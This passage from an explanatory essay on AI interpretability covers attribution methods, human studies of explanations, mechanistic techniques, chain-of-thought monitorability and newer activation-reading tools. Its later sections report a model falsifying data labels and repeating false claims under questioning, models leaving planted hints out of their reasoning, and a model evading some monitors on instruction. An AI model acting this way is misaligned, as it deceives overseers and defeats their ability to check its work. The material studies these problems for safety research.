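The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input, that the baseline includes some values outside the range in question, and that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet the last condition. Under these assumptions, we can keep a model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and change it near the baseline until the attribution takes any value we choose.

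A feature with a score of zero may therefore still matter. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. That conclusion requires further assumptions about the model.

A worst-case theorem may not describe how trained networks behave, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested some. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and recorded how the output changed. They then tried to predict from the attributions whether raising the feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. With SHAP and integrated gradients, their predictions were about as accurate as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images,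 no method did much better than guessing. However, the image tests treated single pixels as features, and people usually read a saliency map by its regions.

The theorem does not apply to gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, because they describe the model near the input and need not account for the whole difference from a distant baseline. The gradient reliably predicts the effect of sufficiently small changes, but it may be wrong about a change as large as £5,000. All the methods recover the behaviour of a linear model, which is too simple to meet the second assumption. The theorem also does not limit what someone can learn by changing the input and running the model again.

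### Running the model again

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on different inputs to answer it. Suppose we want to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% can move the output by at least 1%, and we know that the output never changes faster than the feature does. By their formula, if the effect exists, a randomly chosen value within that range has at least a 40% chance of revealing it, so five tries have at least a 92% chance. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. They estimate that testing ten pixels, such as those of a watermark on an X-ray, would take roughly 20,000 runs.

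Attributions remain useful partly because they can save time by suggesting which few pixels to test first. A wrong suggestion wastes only the time spent on the test. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* likewise treats explanations as signals to use alongside other debugging and validation. Treating an attribution as proof that a model ignores race is much riskier, because developers may then never test whether it does. Barez and colleagues describe recent calls for interpretability claims to be reproducible and falsifiable. For example, "the watermark matters" becomes such a claim once someone states how much removing the watermark should change the output.

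Like permutation importance, these tests have the weakness that the altered inputs may be unlike anything in the training data. Krishna and colleagues describe a method called Remove and Retrain, which trains the model again without the features an explanation ranks highest. The altered inputs then resemble the training data, but the test requires access to the training process, and the retrained model is not the one the explanation described.

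Krishna and colleagues also cite work showing that people can manipulate explanations from methods such as LIME and SHAP to make a biased model appear fair. Rudin argues that because post-hoc explanations are unreliable, high-stakes decisions should use models people can read. But even an explanation that is certain to be faithful may not help its reader.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels by how closely they resemble real use. Application-grounded evaluation tests a system with real users doing the real task. For example, a system that gives homework hints succeeds if students do better on a later test. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the system's explanations with ones that people write for the same task, since an explanation might help more than no explanation but less than a colleague's advice.

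Human-grounded evaluation uses simplified tasks, such as asking lay volunteers to predict the model's output. Researchers may also ask people to choose the better of two explanations, but this measures only their preference, and they may prefer the more plausible one. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal measure instead of people. It suits immature methods and cases where testing on people would be unethical.

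The randomization checks and the theorem belong to this last level. They can show that a method is unfit for a purpose, but a method that passes every such test may still not help its users do their work better.

### Do people notice the model's mistakes?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model, a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predictions, which were the same for everyone on nearly all the apartments. The weights were perfectly faithful because they were the model itself, so any difference between the groups came from how people used them.

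In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature model with its weights were the best at predicting its output. But they did not follow the model's predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Following them would have helped, because the model was more accurate than its users on ordinary apartments.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and made no adjustment for the odd combination, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The second experiment repeated the result with prices scaled down to typical American levels. In the third, people made their own estimate before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared.

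Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a message that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People who saw the model's weights again did worse without the message, but with it the groups did not differ significantly. A warning about unusual inputs may therefore be more useful in daily work than a display of the weights. The weights did help the researchers, who designed the misleading apartments after reading them and noticing how much a bathroom added to the predicted price. But the researchers had plenty of time to search for faults, while the participants had to judge one apartment after another.

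Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations of individual recommendations. They argue that earlier studies overstated the benefit of explanations because the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one such study, on fake reviews, people were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI and its explanations, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their accuracy, whether or not they understood it.

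Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer logic questions from the American law school entrance exam. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually a set of words highlighted by LIME. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. With the AI's help, people were right 89% of the time when they saw only its recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw words supporting the recommendation. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

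The averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, people who saw explanations did slightly better even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes there were obvious to most people. Explanations prepared by an expert did no better than LIME's on the reviews, so poor highlighting was probably not the main problem. Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the case for the second most likely answer when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

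### Explanations and advice from language models

A language model can add a fluent explanation to any answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such an explanation argues that the answer is correct and may not describe why the model gave it. In Miller's terms, it is a justification. In the paper's experiments, as in Bansal's, explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Links to sources worked better, because they reduced reliance on incorrect answers while still increasing reliance on correct ones, though less than explanations did. People also relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies, presumably because these gave them a reason to doubt it.

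Making people more cautious is not enough for them to use a model's advice well. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes an experiment in which 400 people answered logic and estimation questions, received a language model's advice and then answered again. The advice came with a disclaimer, with its uncertain parts highlighted, or with the answer left implicit. These changes reduced reliance on bad advice but generally did not make people better at telling when to accept advice, and in some conditions people grew more confident after wrongly relying on it.

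The finding that explanations increase reliance on wrong answers has therefore held up with language models. Krishna's percentages come from much smaller networks and may not carry over, but the methods still define "contributed" differently, so there is reason to expect them to disagree. The impossibility theorem still holds because it is a proof. Bilodeau and colleagues state it for continuous features and write that it extends to features with more than a few possible values. A document has only two possible values, present in the prompt or absent, so the theorem does not directly cover attributions to whole documents.

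Such attributions can still be ambiguous. The two fraud models, for example, had identical Shapley values but gave different scores without the new-device warning. Someone who needs to know whether an answer depends on a particular document can test this by deleting the document and generating new answers.

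## What can be learned from the inside of a neural network?

Deleting a document can show that an answer depends on it, but not how the model used it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find this out by studying the network's activations and parameters. Barez and colleagues require such work to engage with the model's internals and to make causal claims, which researchers test by changing something inside the model and observing the effect.

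*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the field more broadly, as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms people can understand. This definition includes methods that only observe the network. Under the stricter criteria, observations can only suggest hypotheses, and researchers must intervene on the network to test them.

Most recent work studies transformers. In a transformer, each token has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that passes through every layer. Attention heads and small networks called MLP blocks, which process each position separately, both add their results to the stream:

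stream after layer L = the token's starting numbers + everything the heads and MLP blocks have added so far

Because the contributions add up, a researcher can remove or replace one of them and let the rest of the computation run as usual.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that predicts a property from a model's activations. Kim's concept activation vectors got their direction from a linear probe. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a simpler version. If three neurons (units of the network) have average activations of 0.8, 0 and 0.35 while a model processes text about cats, the line from zero to that point is the "cat" direction.

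A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a property, but the model may not use that information. Suppose a layer of a loan model holds two numbers, a for income and b for age, and the next layer computes 3a + 0b. A probe can read age perfectly from b, but changing b has no effect on the decision. Even if we removed b, a probe could still guess age from a, because older applicants tend to earn more. Changing a would change the decision because a represents income, so the change would not show that the model uses age.

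A probe with many parameters can compute a property itself instead of detecting it in the network. For example, a large enough classifier could recognise cats from raw pixels, before the network had computed anything. Researchers therefore usually keep probes simple. But a simple probe can fail even when the network stores the information, if it is stored in a more complicated form.

Researchers have to intervene on a model to find out whether it uses the information a probe detects. One approach, amnesic probing, removes the information from the activations and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Kim's method partly addressed the question by estimating how a small change in the activations along the probe's direction would affect the model's output.

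### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation replaces part of a network's activations with zeros or with their average. Activation patching replaces them with the values from a run on a different input. In both cases,

effect of part S = M(normal run) − M(run with S replaced)

where M is some measure of the output. For example, we might give a model "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and measure its score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". Suppose the result is 4, and that it is −4 when the prompt mentions the Colosseum instead. We run the Eiffel Tower prompt again, but give one attention head the activations it had on the Colosseum prompt. If the difference falls to 1, the head has an effect of 3, compared with 8 for changing the whole prompt. Path patching is more precise. It changes only what one component passes to another and leaves its other connections alone.

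A part of the network may be in use even if removing it has no effect. If two heads each supply the answer, removing only one may change nothing, as with the two documents that contained the same evidence. Later parts of the network also sometimes compensate for a missing one, which researchers call the hydra effect. Altered activations, like shuffled data, may be unlike anything the network normally processes, and setting activations to zero can damage behaviour for that reason alone.

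Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic boosted a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge inside their model Claude. Claude then mentioned the bridge in its answers, even when it was irrelevant, until they reversed the change. This shows that the pattern can make Claude mention the bridge, but not that Claude relies on this pattern alone whenever the subject comes up. Barez and colleagues make the same point about refusal. Researchers have found a direction that makes models refuse more or fewer requests, but the models may represent refusal in other ways too.

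### Superposition

In this field, a feature is a pattern of activations that stands for one concept, not an input variable. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts rather than to a single feature. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features have to share neurons.

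Three features can share two neurons if we represent them as unit vectors 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). When several features are active, the network adds their vectors. To read a feature, we multiply the two neurons' activations by the matching entries of its vector and add the products.

| Active features | Activations | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
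|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is active, the false readings for B and C are negative, so a rule that turns negative numbers into zero removes them. When A and B are both active, A and B each read 0.5, half their true strength. When all three are active, they cancel out and each reads 0.

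The arrangement works well if features are rarely active together. If each of the three features is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only about 3 inputs in 10,000, compared with half of all inputs if each is active half the time. With thousands of dimensions, a network can also use nearly perpendicular directions, which makes the interference from any one feature much smaller than 0.5.

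Neither neuron in the example represents just one feature. The first takes the value 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, and the second takes 0.87 for B and −0.87 for C. Someone who studied the neurons one at a time would struggle to find the three features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) says that polysemantic neurons seriously hindered early attempts to reverse-engineer that image network, and that researchers suspected superposition was the cause.

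Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others showing that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Some neurons may also only appear polysemantic. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggests that a direction may stand for a single concept that the researcher does not recognise. For example, someone who had never studied thermodynamics might see no pattern in a direction that tracks entropy.

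### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of a few features, a program might be able to recover the features from many examples. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to do this at one place in a larger network. Its encoder turns the activations h into a long list of feature strengths z, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to rebuild h. Training minimises

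‖h − rebuilt h‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in z)

The squared distance measures the reconstruction error. The other term is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. A more direct penalty would count the active features, but the count stays the same when a strength changes slightly, so it provides no gradient for training. Designers usually fix the length of each direction at 1. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, without using fewer features.

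In the example with A, B and C, suppose the dictionary already contains the right three directions and the activations are (0.5, 0.87). Strengths of (1, 1, 0) rebuild the activations exactly, with a penalty of 2λ. Strengths of (1.5, 1.5, 0.5) also do so, because the three vectors add up to zero, but the penalty rises to 3.5λ. The penalty therefore favours the correct strengths, (1, 1, 0).

The penalty can also distort the answer. When only A is active, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the autoencoder gives A a strength of 0.9 instead of 1. Some newer designs avoid this shrinkage by keeping only the k largest strengths and dropping the penalty. If the dictionary has a spare entry and A and B often occur together, training can also add a direction for "A and B" and rebuild (0.5, 0.87) from that one feature, which cuts the penalty from 2λ to λ. The dictionary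 would then list a combination of two of the network's features as a single feature.

The autoencoder returns directions without labels. To label one, people or language models read the inputs that activate it most and describe what these have in common. Such dictionaries now contain millions of features. Barez and colleagues report that many features respond to a single concept more consistently than neurons do, and that steering with some of them changes the model's behaviour. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports that sparse autoencoders split some of InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons into cleaner features.

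Labels based on the examples that activate a feature most strongly can overstate what the feature represents. Astral Codex Ten mentions a feature that researchers took to mean "God", and notes that such features might also respond to vaguely religious text or to text with no logical connection to the label. Geirhos raised the same objection to feature visualization.

A probe often works better than a sparse autoencoder for detecting a concept that researchers can name and label in advance. Barez and colleagues cite a benchmark in which simple probes beat sparse autoencoders at this task. The advantage of a sparse autoencoder is that its dictionary may contain concepts nobody thought to test.

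### Circuits and attribution graphs

A dictionary lists the features a network represents, but doesn't show how the network computes one feature from another. To learn that, researchers look for circuits, which are sets of connected parts like those Gao's team found in its sparse transformers. A well-known example involves attention heads called induction heads. If a text mentions "Mrs Okafor" and later reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier "Mrs" and raises the score for "Okafor". The rule should work for any repeated sequence, so researchers can test it on names that were not in the model's training data.

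Automatic methods search for circuits by testing connections. ACDC works backwards from the output, patching each connection in turn and deleting it if the result changes by less than a chosen threshold. This requires a separate run for every connection. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass, by multiplying each gradient by the difference in activations between the two runs. Because it assumes that the output changes linearly between them, it can miss a decisive connection where the function is flat, just as gradient saliency can miss a decisive pixel.

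These methods usually find circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks, which may be hard to interpret themselves. An attribution graph uses features instead and covers a single prompt. Barez and colleagues describe how Ameisen and others (2025) build one:

1. Train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, to predict what the MLP blocks will add to the stream. Each of its features reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones.
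2. Run the original model on the prompt and record where its attention heads look and how it rescales its activations.
3. Replace the MLP blocks with the transcoder, hold the recorded quantities fixed, and add a correction at each layer for whatever the transcoder gets wrong.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, then remove the weak connections.

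Fixing these quantities makes the remaining steps linear, so the contributions to a feature add up. For example, if a feature has a strength of 2, and each unit of strength adds 0.3 along a later feature's input direction, the connection between them has a weight of 0.6.

Anthropic's researchers used this kind of tracing to study how Claude rhymes. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it answered with a line ending in "rabbit". TIME reports that Claude had begun to consider rhyming words at the line break and wrote the second line to end in "rabbit", though the researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only at the end of that line. Researchers can test a reading like this by suppressing the "rabbit" feature at the line break and checking whether the second line still ends the same way.

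The corrections make the substitute model match the original exactly on the prompt, but they would do this for any set of features, so the match is no evidence that the features are right. A better check is to replace the MLP blocks without adding the corrections. In an 18-layer model, the substitute and the original then had the same most likely next token on only about half of the prompts. The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show what a head passed on but not why the head attended to the tokens it did.

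### How far each result reaches

Nearly all this work is post-hoc, apart from research on networks trained to be sparse. All the methods need access to activations, but they differ in how much of the model's behaviour a result covers:

| Method | Result | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A direction that predicts a chosen property | Inputs like those in its training set |
| Activation patching | The effect of replacing one part | One prompt, or an average over many |
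| Sparse autoencoder | A dictionary of features | Aims to be global, for one place in the network |
| Task circuit | Components that carry out a task | The prompts that define the task |
| Attribution graph | Connections between active features | One prompt |

Even a detailed attribution graph is a local explanation, so the graph for one couplet does not show that Claude plans every rhyme. A dictionary is meant to be global, but the autoencoder learns it from a sample of text, so it will lack any feature that never appears in that sample.

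### Do the findings hold up?

If a dictionary recovered a network's true features, training it twice should give the same result. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features reappear when the random seed, the number that determines an autoencoder's starting parameters, changes. Common features with clear meanings tend to be stable, while rare ones vary most, which is a problem for anyone looking for rare behaviour. Barez and colleagues conclude that researchers should present a dictionary as one valid approximate description of the activations, not as the network's true features.

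Features can also have gaps. A feature for words that start with S may stay inactive on "short" because a separate feature for "short" already represents its first letter. This is called absorption, and it saves one active feature, as the combined "A and B" feature did. Anyone who used the general feature as a detector would miss the word. In splitting, one feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. A feature for "bank" might usefully split into features for investment banks and river banks, but a larger dictionary may also produce features that respond to the word "bank" in any context. The number of concepts a researcher finds therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

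The randomization test for saliency maps can be adapted to autoencoders. Researchers can train one autoencoder on the real network and another on a network with random weights. If both reach the same score, that score isn't evidence of something the real network learned. Common summary scores are often too similar to distinguish the two.

Circuits have a similar problem, because more than one can explain the same behaviour. If either of two heads can copy a name, a circuit with only one of them reproduces the behaviour, whichever one it is. A researcher who stopped after finding the first might wrongly expect the behaviour to disappear without it. Barez and colleagues write that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, and that the parts left out may handle unusual cases.

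They also complain that researchers often accept explanations because they seem plausible, without testing them rigorously. Their survey proposes a common framework with five dimensions of evaluation, to assess properties such as validity, faithfulness, causal relevance and robustness. For a single dictionary feature, they recommend three tests:

- Necessity: does the concept disappear from the model's output when we remove the feature?
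- Sufficiency: does the concept appear when we activate only this feature?
- Specificity: does the feature affect this concept and nothing else?

The Golden Gate Bridge experiment is evidence that activating the feature is sufficient to make Claude talk about the bridge. To test whether the feature is also necessary, researchers would have to suppress it and ask Claude about the bridge. If Claude still answered normally, other features must also carry the information. Even a mechanism that passes both tests may not give reliable control, because an intervention that works on one task or model may fail on another.

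### Are neurons legible after all?

Dictionaries became popular because single neurons seemed too mixed to interpret. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, disputed that view on 15 October 2026 in an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped establish the view as a co-author of influential work on InceptionV1 in 2020.

One of that network's neurons responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers long cited it as an example of arbitrary mixing. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes lower its activation. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, pool tables activate it but a dobermann's face does not.

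Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixture to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect things related to what it first detected. In one example from the essay, quoted by thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, a language neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another neuron responded to "pr", some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. Cammarata decoded the addresses and found that they contained "pr" words. On this account, neurons group similar things, whereas under superposition they can represent unrelated things that rarely occur together.

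He also gives figures for whole models. In 2023, while at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. With newer AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer model, he counted poles, apparently the positive and negative sides of each neuron's range. About 90% had one main function, often with small offshoots, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters and promises the details in a companion paper.

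The 70% figure comes from 500 neurons, so its margin of error is only about four percentage points either way. It depends much more on what counts as one main meaning. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose and that several of his examples still look polysemantic. thezvi adds that the two figures in the rise from 1.7% to 90% are not comparable. People looking for a common theme in a set of examples can often find one, so a better test would be to give someone only the neuron's label and ask them to predict which new inputs activate it.

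Clean poles also do not rule out superposition. In the example with A, B and C, two neurons store three features, yet three of the four poles respond to only one feature each: the first neuron's positive side to A, the second's positive side to B, and the second's negative side to C. Tighter packing would be easier to notice. If we spaced five features evenly around the circle, with one along the first neuron's axis, every pole would respond to at least two of them. So if Cammarata's audit is right, it is evidence against heavy packing in strong activations, but weak activations might still carry mixed information. Barez and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to train networks with cleaner neurons, in which features remained packed into the small activations and later layers could amplify them.

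Reactions to the essay have varied widely. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that people may remember it as a major moment in scientific history. OpenAI employees may have an interest in praising the essay, since the company had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, is sympathetic but cautious. He writes in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about the neurons but wrong about the implications. Nanda called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

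Nanda's other objection would apply even if every label were correct. He worries that researchers could understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In an example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. Labelling the neurons one by one would not reveal this, because the danger would lie in how later parts of the network respond to the combination.

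## Can a model's reasoning be read as ordinary text?

A written account of a model's reasoning would be much easier to use than labels for thousands of separate neurons. But Lipton warned that explanations in words can be plausible without being faithful, and his warning applies especially to language models. The system he described produced convincing sentences because it had learned to imitate human players, and language models have learned from far more human explanation.

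How much a text can show about a model's reasoning depends on where the text comes from. A reason the model gives after answering cannot have helped produce the answer, but a chain of thought, which the model writes before answering, may have. A tool that translates activations into words starts from numbers the model computed, but it may translate them wrongly.

### Reasons given afterwards

When a user asks a language model why it gave an answer, the model predicts a likely reply. Its attention heads let the reply draw on the computation behind the answer, but the reply may be only what a person would guess after reading the conversation.

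There is some evidence that models can report on their own activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Lindsey in which researchers added a direction for a concept to a model's activations, and the model could sometimes report the concept. The model is unlikely to have guessed the concept from the text, because it came from the added direction and not from the conversation. But the paper also mentions that models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes their behaviour, may be unable to state the trigger even when researchers can detect it in the activations.

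A model's report also depends on the model's honesty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of the language model GPT-6 Astra by Apollo Research, a company that studies deception by AI systems. In the test, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. When the testers asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or did not correct them.

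### Why a chain of thought can be useful and incomplete

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out for each token. It can write down an intermediate result and use it as input to the next step. A model might multiply 17 by 24 by writing 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 408. We can test whether it relies on these steps by changing 340 to 350 and letting it continue. If it answers 418, it used the written number in the computation, but if it still answers 408, it got the product some other way.

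A model only has to write down what it cannot work out within its layers. Suppose a physics question includes a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. Attention heads can carry that remark directly to where the model chooses its answer, while the chain of thought discusses only physics. Even if the model used every step it wrote, the text would not show that the remark decided the answer.

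In 2025, researchers at Anthropic measured how often this happens. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as a remark of this kind or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When adding the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In most of these cases, a reader of the reasoning would not have learned why the answer changed.

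Copying a suggested answer takes very little computation, so these figures are less informative about tasks that a model cannot do without writing out its reasoning. A model that needs to write in order to plan a long sequence of actions has fewer ways to leave the plan out of the text.

### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

A safety team may not need a complete account of a model's reasoning. It may only need the text to reveal certain kinds of misbehaviour, a property that researchers call monitorability. OpenAI measured it for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, by having a second model read Astra's chain of thought and answer a question about what Astra had done. Some tests planted a hint and asked whether it had influenced the answer. Others asked which steps a mathematical solution had used, or whether Astra had cheated on a coding task. The score, called g-mean², is

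share of real cases the monitor detects × share of innocent cases it clears

A monitor that detects 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears none of the innocent cases.

OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought was less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes nothing. Most of the gap disappeared among longer chains of thought of equal length, but it remained in two tests. In those two tests, a planted change to the task shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave grounds that looked independent of the change. This is the same omission as in the 2025 test.

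Monitors that saw only Astra's actions and final answers did better than they had with Sol, partly because Astra's answers mentioned the planted change more often in some tests. Monitors that saw everything still generally did worse.

Two further measurements help to explain why. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the difficulty of the competition mathematics problems Astra could solve without writing any reasoning. It expressed difficulty as the time a person would need. The difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI warns that Astra's figure may be too high if similar problems were in its training data. If the increase is real, Astra can do much more work than Sol without writing anything a monitor could read.

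The other measurement is how well a model can follow instructions about its chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When OpenAI asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about something else, Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk in its chain of thought and then answered correctly. Astra could also evade some monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. When a problem needed written reasoning, though, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the steps inside unrelated text.

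OpenAI does not know why this control increased. It found that control over the chain of thought grew during reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, along with the model's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning. Training that penalises suspicious reasoning could also increase this control, because a model can learn to write more acceptable reasoning without changing what it does, but OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra had no significant training of this kind.

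These results do not mean that Astra misbehaves more than Sol, and OpenAI reports that it breaks safety and security restrictions less often. However, that judgement rests partly on monitoring, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that developers need auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

### The Jacobian lens

One alternative is to look in the activations for words the model has not written. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, named after the mathematical term for a table of derivatives. It works as follows:

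1. Run the model on about a thousand ordinary texts. At a chosen layer, calculate how a small change to each activation would change the final layer at later positions.
2. Average these tables of derivatives over the positions and texts.
3. Combine the average with the model's own last step, which turns the final layer into scores for tokens. This gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary.
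4. For a new text, multiply the layer's activations by the matching entries of each direction and add the products. The tokens with the highest totals are the reading.

Suppose a layer has two activations. Raising the first by one unit raises the later score for "spider" by 0.5 on average, and raising the second by one unit lowers it by 0.1. If the activations are 4 and 2, the reading for "spider" is 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.8. The method doesn't require labeled data or training a second network, because the weights 0.5 and −0.1 come from the model's own derivatives.

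An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's last step directly to a middle layer, and in early layers it returns mostly nonsense. The Jacobian lens accounts for what the later layers usually do. It averages their effects over many texts, so it shows what a model is disposed to say at some point, not necessarily as the next word. But opposite effects in different texts can cancel out in the average, as in a partial dependence plot.

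The researchers checked the readings by changing the model's internal activity. A question about the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs" never mentions spiders, yet the lens found "spider" inside the model. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps redirected between 54% and 70% of the answers. Anthropic adds that the model can use one active concept in many ways, for example using "France" to give the country's capital, currency or continent.

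The researchers also removed the ten strongest directions at each position. The models could still classify text, but they could no longer reason through several steps. They did much better on mathematics problems when they could write out their reasoning. This supports the idea that a chain of thought can take over work that a model would otherwise do without writing it out.

The lens covers only a small part of what a model does. About 25 concepts are active at a time in the middle layers, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. Anthropic found that fluent writing, grammar and the recall of simple facts mostly do not depend on them. A well-practised harmful habit might not depend on them either. Each reading is a single token, so the lens also cannot show how concepts relate. For example, "test" and "hide" might appear together because the model is hiding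 something from a test or because it is reading about someone else doing so.

Some readings are wrong. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that certain positions contribute very noisy derivatives that corrupt the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, calculates a separate table for each group, learns weights that mostly discard the bad groups, and filters out spurious tokens. In their tests, this version found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, but they ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

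### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations in full sentences. Karvonen and colleagues introduced the term in December 2025. In the training that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe, researchers take an activation from a conversation about which they already know some fact, such as that the user asked for the next reply to include a paradox about quantum mechanics. They insert the activation into the oracle's input in place of a token, ask a question about the conversation, and train the oracle to give the answer that the known fact supports. Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles answer better if they first learn to reconstruct text from activations.

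The labelled answers are the only check on the oracle during this stage. Researchers can label what language a text is in, but they can't label what a model wants or whether it is deceiving them, so they have to hope that the training carries over to these questions, which matter most to safety. The oracle could also guess an answer from the wording of the question. If asked whether a model believes its user is Russian, it could say yes because the question makes that seem likely, without reading the belief from the activation.

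Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and saw both problems. Simply rewording the questions shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. When asked about an activation from a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers think their narrow training data probably made both problems worse.

### Natural language autoencoders

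Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found a training signal that needs no labelled questions. Their natural language autoencoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it passes the activation through a written description instead of a list of features. It consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study:

1. Researchers record the activations at one position in a middle or late layer.
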